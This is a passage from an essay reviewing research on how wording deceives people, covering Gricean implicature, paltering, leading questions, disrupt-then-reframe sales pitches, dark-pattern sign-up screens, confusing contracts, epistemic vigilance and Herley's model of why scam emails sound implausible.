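| Quality | "No, never." | There was no accident, because the seller would not lie |
| Quantity | "Someone scraped the door in a car park." | The scrape was the only damage |
| Relation | "It passed its inspection last month." | The inspection is relevant, so the answer must be no |
| Manner | "It's had bits of bodywork over the years." | Nothing happened that was serious enough to name |

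Only the first answer is false. With each of the others, the buyer forms the false belief by assuming that the seller is trying to answer the question. Real messages often break several maxims at once. For instance, Mary's remark about Valentino's illness withheld the information John wanted and changed the subject.

McCornack and colleagues tested the theory by asking people to rate the honesty of messages like these. People rated all four kinds as less honest than full disclosure, and outright falsehoods as the least honest. Because the raters knew the facts, their ratings show what informed people regard as deceptive but not how many buyers would have believed the seller.

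Scott Jacobs, Edwin Dawson and Dale Brashers objected in 1996 to treating the four categories as parallel. They argued that every deceptive message breaks the maxim of quality in what it implies, and that breaking the other maxims is a way of getting the false implication across. A seller who changes the subject, for example, deceives the buyer only if the buyer takes the new subject as an answer, and the seller believes that answer is false. This account seems right, and it explains why vague or irrelevant answers sometimes deceive no one. A buyer who notices that the seller has dodged the question may become more suspicious.

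The same reasoning may apply to frames. *On glasses half full or half empty* (Caamaño-Alegre, 2021) explains framing effects through presuppositions and default implicatures, which listeners draw automatically unless something in the context stops them.

### Presupposition and leading questions

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. "When did you stop overcharging customers?" presupposes that the overcharging happened, and answering "in March" or "last year" concedes that it did. Unlike implicatures, which usually come from answers, presuppositions can be built into questions, and people busy working out an answer may not challenge them.

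In a well-known 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other, with the verb varying between students. The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed" and 31.8 mph for "contacted". In a second experiment with 150 students, Loftus and Palmer waited a week and then asked whether there had been any broken glass. There hadn't, but 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of the 50 who weren't asked about speed.

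The speed estimates are limited evidence. Only nine students were given each verb, and some later researchers who repeated the speed question found no reliable difference between the verbs. The students also had little besides the verb to guide their estimates. On average, they put a crash staged at 20 mph at about 38 mph, and two crashes staged at 40 mph at about 36 and 40. Someone who can't judge the speed and assumes that the questioner knows something about the accident has good reason to use the verb as a clue. The verb should therefore have less effect on witnesses who saw clearly or who distrust the questioner.

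Loftus got a clearer result in 1975, when she showed 150 students a film of a car on a country road and asked half of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn. The film contained no barn. A week later, 17% of these students said they had seen one, compared with 3% of the students whose question hadn't mentioned it. Most of the students who were asked about the barn therefore resisted the suggestion. Nobody had anything at stake, so we can't infer from the experiment how many people would accept a false presupposition about a debt or a contract.

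### Paltering and implied claims

Paltering is the use of implicature to deceive. Rogers and colleagues begin with President Bill Clinton, who told a television interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the statement true. Viewers naturally took it to mean there had never been one.

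Their other example is a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate and wants to keep the salary down. The recruiter tells the candidate that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. Both statements are true, but they suggest that there is another suitable candidate. If the recruiter had said nothing, the deception would have worked only if the candidate already believed this.

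Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. Many negotiators preferred paltering to lying, and those who paltered did about as well as those who lied. Palterers were likely to get more from a deal than negotiators who told the truth, but were also more likely to reach no deal. According to the NZ Herald, 52% of experienced negotiators on a Harvard course admitted to paltering.

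People who palter misjudge how it looks to others. They think it is more ethical than lying because their words were true, but targets who discover the truth judge the two about equally harshly. Targets are especially critical when the misleading statement answered a direct question. This fits Grice's account, since a question shows what information the listener wants.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, lost tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where Gino's collaborators report who collected their data, three of the other four authors state that Gino helped to collect data only for this paper's second pilot study, and the fourth doesn't know. These statements offer some reassurance about the paper.

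Advertisers can palter to millions of people at once. In 1977, the psychologist Richard Harris played mock commercials to students. Some asserted that a pill would get people through the winter without colds, while others put two instructions side by side: "Get through a whole winter without colds. Take Eradicold pills." Students tended to treat the implied claims as if the advertiser had stated them. They were applying the maxim of relation, because the first sentence is relevant to the advertisement only if the pills prevent colds.

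American law already recognises this kind of deception. The Federal Trade Commission asks how consumers acting reasonably would understand an advertisement as a whole. In 1991 it ruled against Kraft, whose commercials about children's need for calcium said that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk. The statement was true, but processing removes roughly 30% of the calcium, and the commission found that viewers would think each slice had all the calcium in five ounces of milk. Regulators who take the second view can therefore do much of their work without deciding which biases consumers have. They need to establish what people took the advertisement to mean and whether that meaning was true.

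### Trust and choice

If people draw inferences about sellers as well as products, a flattering frame should make them trust the seller less. In *Framing, intentions, and trust-choice incompatibility*, Keren (2007) asked people about two butchers selling the same ground beef, one advertising it as 25% fat and the other as 75% lean. Most people trusted the first butcher more, but most also said they would buy from the second.

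People's trust in a butcher who volunteers the less attractive number is easy to explain, because that butcher seems to have nothing to hide. Their choice of the "lean" meat is harder for the second view to explain, because anyone who suspects the butcher of trying to make the meat sound better should give the label less weight. Perhaps people did give it less weight and still found lean meat more appealing, which would mean that pleasant associations matter as well as inference.

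Keren's result suggests that a seller who needs a single purchase can benefit from a positive frame even if customers see through it. A fraudster who needs the victim's confidence for months may do better by admitting to a small fault at the start. That is a guess, since Keren asked people which butcher they would choose and didn't follow them over time. Other sales techniques can also reduce trust in a seller. The UCLA Anderson Review describes experiments in which adding a deliberately inferior option to a menu led people to question the company's motives, which can put them off its other products too.

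### Accurate headlines about vaccines

*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024), gives the largest estimate of the effect true but misleading wording can have. They studied 13,206 links about vaccines that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, as the United States began vaccinating people against COVID-19. Fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as false or misleading. Many others were accurate reports that could still discourage readers from getting vaccinated, such as a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. About 55 million people saw that story on Facebook.

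The headline was true, and the authorities were investigating the death. But readers expect a newspaper to mention two events together only if they are connected, so many would suspect that the vaccine had killed the doctor. When millions of people receive a vaccine, some will die within two weeks for unrelated reasons.

The researchers estimated the total effect in three steps. They first showed 130 headlines to 18,725 people in two experiments and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. They then used ratings from the public and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of all 13,206 links. Finally, they combined these predictions with the number of times people had seen each link on Facebook.

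A flagged story did more harm per view than an unflagged one, but few people saw the flagged stories. Allen, Watts and Rand estimate that flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, while unflagged sceptical stories lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

These numbers come from a model that assumes headlines influence people scrolling through Facebook as they influenced people taking a survey. They also reflect what people intended to do, which is not always what they do. The comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable than either number, because most errors of this sort would affect both numbers.

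The *Tribune* probably didn't mean to mislead anyone, in which case its headline wasn't deceptive. A campaigner who shared the story to make people think the vaccine was deadly would have been paltering, even though the words were the same. Fact-checkers who look only for false statements would miss both cases.

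## Third view: confusing language lowers resistance

According to the third view, someone who can't follow a message stops arguing with it and gives whatever response is easiest. A deceiver can make agreement the easiest response. In the first two views, by contrast, the target understands the words but then misjudges the options or draws a false conclusion.

Part of this idea comes from hypnosis. In 1964 the psychiatrist Milton Erickson described a "confusion technique" for clients who wanted hypnosis but had misgivings about it. He used odd speech patterns and movements to occupy their attention so they would resist less. Kardes, Fennis and colleagues (2007), in *The Role of the Need for Cognitive Closure*, note that salespeople have borrowed these methods for customers who want a product but don't want to pay for it.

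### Why confusion might work

The simplest explanation is that confusion interrupts counter-argument. People who hear a sales pitch usually think of objections to it, but puzzling over a strange phrase leaves them less attention for this. Older research suggests that distraction makes weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so, because distracted people miss both the flaws and the merits. This would help deceivers, who tend to have weak arguments.

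Another explanation is the need for closure, psychologists' term for wanting a firm answer and disliking ambiguity. If confusion is unpleasant, a person may seize on the next clear statement, which can be the offer itself, because it ends the confusion.

Working out what a message means also takes time and effort, and people may sensibly decide not to bother. Someone who gives up on a 40-page contract may be calm and just think that reading it isn't worth the time.

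These explanations make different predictions. If confusion works by interrupting objections, it should help the speaker even when nobody clears it up. If it works through the need for closure, it should help only if a clear offer follows immediately. If people are saving effort, the result depends on what happens when they give up. A householder who gives up on a doorstep pitch closes the door and keeps the money, but a customer who gives up reading a form and submits it with a pre-ticked box has agreed to something.

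### Disrupt-then-reframe

The best-known test of this view is a request technique called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the requester says an odd phrase and then immediately gives a simple reason to agree. Davis and Knowles (1999) introduced it in *A disrupt-then-reframe technique of social influence*, with four studies in which they sold note cards door to door for a charity. They assumed that most residents would like to help but would also resist spending money or doing what a stranger asked.

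The seller used the odd phrase first, saying that the cards cost 300 pennies, then said that this was $3 and added, "It's a bargain". About 65% of households bought cards after this pitch, compared with about 35% after an ordinary one. Kardes and colleagues summarize the results of all four studies: 65% to 90% of people bought after the full technique, compared with 25% to 50% after the comparison pitches.

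Davis and Knowles also tested the parts separately. The technique worked only when the seller gave the price in pennies and then called it a bargain. This counts against the idea that "pennies" just makes a price sound trivial, because the word should then have worked on its own. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of interrupted counter-argument, since the pennies alone should have interrupted people's objections. In the fourth study, each seller knew only one script, so the sellers' enthusiasm for the new technique is unlikely to explain the result.

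Some evidence still supports interruption. Fennis, Das and Pruyn (2004), in *If you can't dazzle them with brilliance, baffle them with nonsense*, ran three experiments and found that people produced fewer counter-arguments to a sales script when it included the technique. The technique also strengthened two other persuasion methods in the same script, one of which involved a series of questions before the request. Interruption may therefore be part of the explanation, and the clear offer may give people something to accept while they are less resistant.

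Kardes and colleagues tested the technique in a European supermarket, where salespeople offered Christmas sweets to 147 shoppers. The salespeople told some shoppers that a box cost 1 euro and was a bargain, and told others that it cost 100 eurocents, then paused for two seconds before saying that this was 1 euro and a bargain. Of the shoppers who heard the second version, 65% bought the sweets, compared with 44% of the others. The researchers counted only shoppers who listened to the whole script, which could inflate the result if the odd price drove some people away. But the price came near the end, so few shoppers had time to leave because of it.

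Saint-Bauzel, Pelt and colleagues (2015), in *Disrupt-Then-Reframe is in the Air*, later found a larger effect in France when the speaker linked the two parts. Earlier tests had succeeded in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland.

### Testing the need for closure

In their second experiment, Kardes and colleagues examined who was most affected. A man approached 155 students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and asked them to join an invented student interest group for 3 euros. The students paid with their own money and then filled in a questionnaire that measured their need for closure. Overall, 30% joined when the man first gave the price as 300 eurocents, compared with 13% when he just said 3 euros.

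Among students with a high need for closure, the technique raised the share who joined from 17% to 43%. Among the rest, the share rose from 9% to 16%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The closure explanation predicts this pattern, but the measure of need for closure has a weakness. The researchers started with 20 questions, found that the answers didn't fit together well, and kept six. They had a statistical reason for their choice, and in the next experiment scores on the six questions correlated closely with scores on the full scale. Still, choosing questions after seeing the data makes it easier to find a pattern that isn't there.

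The third experiment tested the effect of leaving the confusion unresolved. At Indiana University, 137 students watched a video of an actor arguing for a $75 rise in tuition fees. One group heard that the rise was 7,500 pennies, then that this was $75, a really small investment. Another heard only that it was $75 and a really small investment, and a third heard only that it was 7,500 pennies. The students then rated how they would vote, from 1 (definitely against) to 9 (definitely in favour).

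| What the actor said | High need for closure | Low need for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Pennies, then dollars and "small investment" | 4.43 | 3.59 |
| Dollars and "small investment" only | 3.42 | 2.89 |
| Pennies only | 1.60 | 2.78 |

Students with a high need for closure were the most favourable when the actor cleared up the confusion and the most hostile when the actor didn't. Their general attitudes to the fee rise showed the same pattern, and on that measure confusion without a resolution did significantly worse than the plain version. Every average in the table is below 5, the middle of the scale, so the technique softened the students' opposition to paying more, but on average they remained opposed.

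The evidence that ambiguity was the cause is weaker. As the researchers expected, students with a high need for closure reported the most uncertainty after hearing the amount only in pennies. But when Kardes and colleagues tested whether uncertainty explained the technique's effect on attitudes, the result fell just short of statistical significance. They measured uncertainty once, after the video, so they couldn't observe the brief confusion that is supposed to lower resistance.

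### How good the evidence is

Davis and Knowles's studies were small. *Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining* (Feeley, Dietrich and Musone, 2014) reports that some of this research used as few as 20 people per group. In groups of that size, purchase rates of 65% and 35% would mean 13 buyers in one group and 7 in the other. The margin of error on that 30-point gap would be about 30 points either way, so the data would fit a true effect anywhere from zero to 60 points.

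Feeley and colleagues ran their own unpublished test on people leaving events at an American university's arts centre. When students asked for $3 for a medical charity, 31.4% of people gave after hearing the amount in pennies first, compared with 16.3% after an ordinary request. With only about 40 people in each group, the difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is close to what Kardes and colleagues found.

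| Test | Full technique | Ordinary request | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Knowles, charity cards | about 65% | about 35% | 30 |
| Kardes and colleagues, supermarket | 65% | 44% | 21 |
| Kardes and colleagues, student group | 30% | 13% | 17 |
| Feeley and colleagues, charity donations | 31% | 16% | 15 |

Expressed as correlations, these gaps range from about 0.18 to 0.30. The later gaps are smaller than the original, which often happens after a striking first result is published, but the samples are too small to tell whether the effect has really shrunk.

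In a 2009 meta-analysis of 14 comparisons, the communication researchers Christopher Carpenter and Franklin Boster concluded that the technique works. But combining small studies can't replace running a large one, and most of these were done before psychologists began to worry seriously about replication. No large preregistered test, in which researchers commit to their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data, seems to have followed.

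The tests are also narrow, because most of them use the same trick of quoting a price in small coins. Kardes and colleagues suggest that a salesperson might get a similar effect by confusing customers with technical jargon and then explaining the product simply. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A 20-point gain on a 1-euro box of sweets is not evidence of how people respond to a confusing phone call that ends in a request for their savings.

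### Asking for odd amounts

The pique technique also uses a strange request, but its inventors thought it worked by making people more attentive. In 1994 Santos, Leve and Pratkanis had people pose as beggars on a wharf in California. Some asked passers-by for a quarter or any spare change, and others asked for 17 or 37 cents. The odd amounts raised the share who gave from 23% to 37%. The researchers argued that most people refuse beggars automatically and that an unusual amount makes them stop and think.

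Later experiments suggest that conversation matters. When Burger and colleagues repeated the test in 2007, 42% gave after a request for 37 cents and 19% after a request for change. But the people who gave more were the ones who asked what the money was for. An exact amount suggests that the person needs it for something specific, such as bus fare, so the second view can explain this result at least as well as the third.

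Feeley and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect. In the first of their three studies, 15.4% of people gave when asked for $3.17 and 21.4% when asked for $3. In the second, the shares were 21.4% and 25%. People who replied with a question or comment were far more likely to give, but the odd amount didn't make them more likely to reply. The researchers also noticed that many people paid little attention to the person asking, which would have kept the wording from confusing them.

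These studies were too small to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 23% to 37%, a study needs about 165 people in each group, and Feeley and colleagues had between 26 and 42. They also asked for far more money than earlier researchers had.

Across 17 comparisons from six papers, with 2,136 people, the average correlation between asking for an odd amount and getting money or time is about 0.27. That would be unusually large if it held up, since *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, a review of 21 systematic reviews, estimates an average of 0.08 for the methods charities use to raise donations.

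Individual results vary widely around the average, from −0.08 to 0.61. Experiments in France average 0.39 and those in the United States 0.17, but all the French experiments come from papers led by one psychologist, Nicolas Guéguen. Requests for $3.17 show no effect, but all the experiments that used that amount come from Feeley and colleagues. It's therefore impossible to tell whether the country, the amount or the research team makes the difference.

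### Trick questions and hidden terms

The evidence is better for written confusion, and it comes mostly from research on dark patterns, which are interface or dialogue designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports two large experiments on American adults. The first offered nearly 2,000 people a data-protection plan that was free at first and had a monthly charge later.

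About 11% of people accepted when the screen just let them accept or decline. About 26% accepted with the mild version, which recommended accepting and made people who wanted to decline click through an extra step and give a reason. About 42% accepted with the aggressive version, which added several screens about identity theft that people had to wait through, and then a trick question.

The trick question asked people whether they were sure they wanted to decline the plan, and the possible answers were "Yes" and "No, cancel". Someone who doesn't want the plan has to click "Yes", because the question is about declining. But after several refusals, "No" looks like the way to refuse again, and "cancel" looks like a way to cancel the plan. "No" reverses "decline", so it means accepting, and "cancel" refers to cancelling the refusal. People who pick the button that sounds most like a refusal,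 without working through both reversals, therefore accept the plan by mistake.

The trick question contains nothing false and needn't change anyone's opinion of the plan, but it breaks Grice's maxim of manner. In disrupt-then-reframe, people at least decide to buy the cards, whereas a person who falls for a trick question can end up with what they were trying to avoid. That outcome fits the effort-based explanation better than the closure-based one.

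The aggressive version combined several tactics, so its results don't isolate the effect of the trick question. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tactics separately in their second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people. Trick questions were among the most effective, along with hidden information, which put the later charge in less prominent print, and obstruction, which made declining slow. Loaded wording and claims about how many other people had signed up had moderate effects.

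Messages urging people to act at once had no detectable effect, which counts against the first view's explanation of why false scarcity should increase sales. A higher monthly price also did not put people off when the screen used dark patterns. If people were weighing the plan's benefits against its cost, the price should have mattered. More likely, many of them never took in the price or were just trying to get to the next screen.

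Hidden information confuses people differently than a trick question does, because a person who overlooks small print may feel quite certain about what they have agreed to. Careful reading would defeat both tactics, but most people don't read carefully. The same is true of some fees that sellers reveal late in a purchase. Regulators have taken companies to court over confusing sign-up and cancellation pages.

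### Contracts and financial products

Obfuscation means making information needlessly hard to understand or compare. Contracts are an obvious place to look for it. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language*, compared contracts with nine other kinds of English. Contracts had unusually high proportions of rare jargon and of clauses placed in the middle of other clauses, which make readers hold an unfinished clause in memory while they read another. In experiments, 184 people understood and remembered less of passages written this way than of simpler versions with the same content.

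The simpler versions show that much of the difficulty is unnecessary, but not that lawyers write badly on purpose. Many probably copy old contracts because courts have already interpreted them. A clause that nobody understands is deceptive only if somebody wrote or kept it to cause a false belief, though it can cost the customer just as much either way.

Experiments can show whether complexity itself raises prices. In *Buyer Confusion and Market Prices*, Kalaycı and Potters (2011) set up a market in which pairs of sellers chose their products' prices and number of features. Extra features cost the sellers nothing and added no value, but they made it harder for buyers to work out what a product was worth. When products had more features, buyers made more mistakes and sellers charged higher prices. Sellers also earned more from these buyers than from computerised buyers that never made mistakes.

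In *Diagnosing Consumer Confusion and Sub-Optimal Shopping Effort*, Woodward and Hall (2012) measured the cost of confusion in a real market by studying what American home buyers paid mortgage brokers. A borrower could pay the broker in cash, or the lender could pay the broker a commission and recover the money through a higher interest rate. Many borrowers paid both ways, so they had to compare a fee due now with interest spread over many years.

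Borrowers who paid in both ways paid their brokers about twice as much as similar borrowers who paid no cash. Borrowers weren't randomly assigned a payment method, so some of the difference may reflect who chose which kind of loan. But a gap this large is hard to explain unless many borrowers couldn't tell what they were paying, and it fits the result from the laboratory market. Woodward and Hall also estimated that borrowers lost at least $1,000 each by getting quotes from too few brokers.

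A borrower who stops comparing offers may have no false belief about any of them. In that case, a broker who relies on the borrower not comparing offers is, strictly speaking, manipulating the borrower without deceiving them. The broker would be deceiving the borrower if they implied that the commission was free, since the borrower pays for it through the interest rate.

### When confusion makes people refuse

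The main objection to the third view is that confused people often say no. They may suspect a trick, or they may not want to spend money on something they don't understand. The Indiana students who heard only the figure of 7,500 pennies turned against the fee rise, and Davis and Knowles's customers didn't buy many more cards when the seller left out the bargain line. Anyone who claims that confusion generally makes people compliant has to explain these results.

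The effect of confusing language depends partly on when the speaker explains it. People are more likely to agree when the speaker clears up a small confusion at once with an easy offer. If they are left confused, refusing is often the quickest way to end the conversation. Quoting a price as 300 pennies is also harmless, since anyone can check that this is $3. A confusing statement about where someone's pension has gone is much more likely to alarm them, and no disrupt-then-reframe experiment comes close to testing that.

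The outcome on a form depends more on what the designer has made easy. People who don't understand a consent question still have to click something to reach the next page, and the designer decides what each button does. But people confused by a pitch at a doorstep or shop stall can usually leave easily. This may be why written confusion has produced larger and better-supported effects than spoken confusion, though no study has compared the two directly.

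Hard-to-read small print probably doesn't make readers more careful. In a well-known experiment with 41 people, Adam Alter and colleagues found that participants did better on reasoning problems in a hard-to-read font. But the Many Labs II project repeated the experiment and found no benefit, as the blog post *The study that just won't die* explains.

People react when they notice that someone is making things difficult. Luguri and Strahilevitz found a strong backlash against the aggressive version of their sign-up screens but not against the mild one, even though the mild one more than doubled the number of people who accepted. Less educated people were also more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated people. The risk of backlash gives a company that wants customers to renew a good reason to keep its tactics mild, while a fraudster who needs only one payment has much less to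 fear from a victim's anger.

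## Fourth view: wording is a weak lever and people are hard to fool

Sceptics think the other three views underestimate the people who receive deceptive messages. They accept that changing the wording can shift questionnaire answers, but they expect it to matter far less when someone asks for money. They also point out that the effects reported in laboratory studies tend to shrink in field trials and after correction for publication bias. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that even propaganda and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds.

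On this view, frauds succeed because the fraudster lies about the facts, impersonates someone the victim trusts, or contacts so many people that a few will pay. Suppose a caller claims to work for a customer's bank and says that thieves are emptying the customer's account. If that were true, moving the money quickly might be sensible. A customer who moves it has reasoned well enough from false information about the account and the caller, and the caller's exact words add little.

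### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) supply the theory behind this view in *Epistemic Vigilance*, which Mercier co-wrote. They use the term for the mental checks that protect people from misinformation, and argue that people must have such checks because communication wouldn't survive without them. Listeners learn a great deal from others, but a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, and sometimes the speaker does best by lying. If listeners couldn't judge well enough whom to believe, listening would do them more harm than good and they would stop. People talk to each other constantly, so their trust must be reasonably well placed.

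Listeners also check whether a speaker knows the subject and means well, and the answer can change with the situation. For example, Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one.

People also check the content of a remark. To understand it, they call to mind related beliefs, so they tend to notice if it contradicts them. If someone who thinks Gil is a doctor hears from Lucy that he is only 22, they have to doubt either Lucy or Gil's profession, because medical training takes years.

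These checks start early. Two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false, and three-year-olds prefer to learn from people who have been right before. By four, children can predict that a dishonest person will tell them something untrue.

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert had taken the gloomier view that people believe whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards, if they have attention to spare. He based this on experiments in which participants read invented facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them from the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true.

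Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005, other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic belief disappeared. This is a good answer to Gilbert, but it also means that people check very little when a message seems unimportant, as small print often does until they are billed.

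The argument from the survival of communication is also limited, because it shows only that trust is beneficial on average. Someone can be right to trust almost everybody and still lose their savings to one caller. Checks on strangers are especially weak. Sperber and colleagues themselves report that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training and even when the liar is three years old.

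### Why a scammer might want to sound implausible

If most people are hard to fool, a fraudster has to find the few who aren't. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) models this search. The scam in the title begins with an email offering a share of a fortune and ends with the victim sending money. In 51% of such emails collected on one website, the fortune was in Nigeria, and in another 34% it was elsewhere in West Africa. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, and scammers could easily name a different country because the story is invented.

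Herley's explanation is that the email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence. A reply from someone who backs out before paying is a waste of the scammer's time. The model uses these quantities:

- N, the number of people who receive the email;
- d, the share of them who are "viable", meaning that they would pay in the end;
- G, the net gain from each person who pays;
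- C, the cost of corresponding with someone who doesn't;
- tp, the share of viable people who reply (true positives);
- fp, the share of everyone else who replies (false positives).

If the scammer answers every reply, the expected profit is:

R = (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

Suppose a million people receive the email and 100 of them are viable. Each success brings in $2,000 and each false lead costs $20. The reply rates below are invented to show how the formula works.

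| | Plausible email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Other people who reply | 2% (about 20,000) | 0.1% (about 1,000) |
| Gain from victims | $180,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of false leads | about $400,000 | about $20,000 |
| Profit | about −$220,000 | about $60,000 |

The implausible email loses more than half of the victims but removes 95% of the false leads, which turns a large loss into a profit. With these costs, the scammer breaks even when viable people make up C / (G + C), or about 1%, of those who reply. This share is about 0.4% for the plausible email and 3.8% for the implausible one.

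A scammer has to be more selective when fewer people are viable targets, meaning people who would pay. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer is fairly good at telling viable people from others. If one person in ten is viable, a scammer using the most profitable strategy defrauds about 8.2% of the population. If one in 100 is viable, the scammer defrauds only 0.34%. A 10-fold drop in viable people thus produces a 24-fold drop in victims, because many people who would have paid are now too expensive to find.

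This fits the sceptics' view that the public mostly sees through scams. But Herley has no data on which emails make money, as Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails, copying an easy and familiar format, while a few scammers with better stories earn more. That would explain the email counts just as well. Herley has shown that an implausible message can be profitable, but not that scammers choose one for that reason.

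The result also depends on the cost of a false lead. If the cost in the example fell from $20 to $1, the plausible email would earn about $160,000 and the implausible one about $79,000. The plausible email earns more whenever a false lead costs less than about $5.

In this model, wording has a large effect on the scammer's income because it selects who replies, even though it persuades nobody who would otherwise have refused. An experiment that measured only readers' trust would find that the email reduced it, and could easily fail to show why anyone would send it.

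### Competing frames

Most framing experiments give each person one description of a problem, with nobody to dispute it. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman tested what happens when there is some competition, using four framing problems, including a version of the disease problem. Some participants read a problem in one wording and answered alone. Others also read the opposite wording, or discussed the problem in small groups before answering. In some groups everyone had read the same wording, and in others members had read different ones.

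People who saw a single wording and answered alone showed the usual framing effects. Seeing the opposite wording, or talking to people who had read it, greatly reduced the effects and often removed them. Discussion reduced the effects less when everyone in the group had read the same wording.

Those problems involved equivalency framing. Dennis Chong and Druckman studied emphasis framing in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), which asked adults and students about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first found out which arguments people considered strong, such as protecting open space as a reason for the growth limits and economic cost as a reason against them. They then varied which arguments participants read and how often.

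A strong argument on its own moved opinion, while a weak one did little, even when people read it more than once. Two strong arguments on opposite sides left people close to where they would have been had they read neither. When a weak argument faced a strong one, it sometimes pushed people further towards the strong one's side.

These results should reassure anyone who worries that the side with the most airtime will always win. They are less reassuring about deception, because a "strong" argument was one that people found convincing, and a false argument can be convincing. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing without eliminating it.

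Competition also helps only if it reaches the person making the choice. Voters usually hear from both sides, and shoppers can often look at another shop's label. Nobody contradicts a fraudster on the phone unless the victim talks to someone else. Herley expects anyone who consults sensible relatives or friends to drop out of the Nigerian scam. Similarly, Druckman's participants did better after talking to people who had read a different version. Fraudsters therefore have good reason to ask for secrecy.

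### When forceful wording backfires

People also resist messages they have no reason to think false. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists three motives: concern about deception, reluctance to change, and a sense that the message threatens one's freedom. Psychologists call the response to such a threat reactance. A person who feels that someone is taking away a choice wants to restore it, and may do so by ignoring the advice or doing the opposite.

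Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The typical study compared commands such as "must" and "have to" with suggestions such as "could" and "consider". Commands made people feel that their freedom was threatened, according to Petrova's (2026) news report *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, which credits the study to the wrong authors. People who felt this way were angrier and thought of more objections, and those who reacted like that were less likely to accept the advice, though this last link was fairly weak. Results varied widely between studies, and adding more forceful features to a message didn't reliably make the reaction stronger.

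Another meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Shi and Li, 2025), found a correlation of 0.21 between forceful language and anger, and −0.23 between anger and persuasion. If anger causes people to reject advice, multiplying the two correlations gives an effect of forceful language on persuasion, through anger, of about −0.05. For advice that half of people accept, forceful wording would then put off about five people in every 100. This estimate may be too high, because people who already dislike the advice are probably more likely to get angry at it.

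Some experiments also use wording that no sensible campaign would choose. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* criticises an earlier study of organ donation in which the forceful message began "Stop the denial!" and told readers what a reasonable person would do. Milder messages can succeed even with an audience that researchers expect to resist. Some studies had suggested that telling American conservatives about the scientific consensus on climate change provokes reactance. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found that consensus messages had a small positive effect on attitudes overall.

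Pushy language therefore does provoke reactance, but the effect is usually small. This only partly supports the sceptics, because if wording has little power to persuade people, it also has little power to put them off, and a scammer's threats won't necessarily make everyone hang up. In Herley's model, losing the people who get angry may not matter to the scammer if they would never have paid anyway. Shi and Li also found practically no difference in reactance between messages about gains and messages about losses (r = −0.02), so a deceiver who stresses losses doesn't seem to provoke more of it.

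### Replies from the other views

Supporters of the second view can use the sceptics' own theory against them. If people test a message against what they already believe, one that fits will pass. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that this lets a speaker get past a listener's defences. In their example, Barbara thinks that Steve has a girlfriend, and Andy has just said that he doubts it. Barbara mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot, which Andy can accept, and leaves him to draw the conclusion rather than contradicting him. Barbara is being honest, but a palterer could use the same method.

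Expectations also help outright liars. Suppose a fraudster has broken into a home buyer's email account and, just before the deposit is due, writes in the solicitor's name with new bank details. The buyer is expecting a message like this from the solicitor at about this time. Sceptics can fairly classify the case as stolen trust, since the wording only needs to be unremarkable. But the case still counts against the fourth view's claim that people are hard to fool. People can be easy to fool even where wording is a weak lever, so evidence for one of the view's two claims isn't evidence for the other.

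Defenders of the first view reply differently. They say that vigilance protects beliefs, but framing doesn't need to change any beliefs to work. Tversky and Kahneman's students, for instance, had no false statement to catch. Defenders of the third view can make the same objection using Luguri and Strahilevitz's trick question, which can work without changing anyone's opinion of the plan. Sceptics need evidence that such effects are small, because evidence that people are good at rejecting false claims doesn't settle the question.

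Even a small effect can be profitable if messages are cheap to send. Suppose a company emails 10 million people and a new phrase raises the share who sign up from 1% to 1.1%. Researchers would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, far more than took part in any of the laboratory experiments described so far. But the phrase would bring in 10,000 extra customers, worth $200,000 at $20 each.

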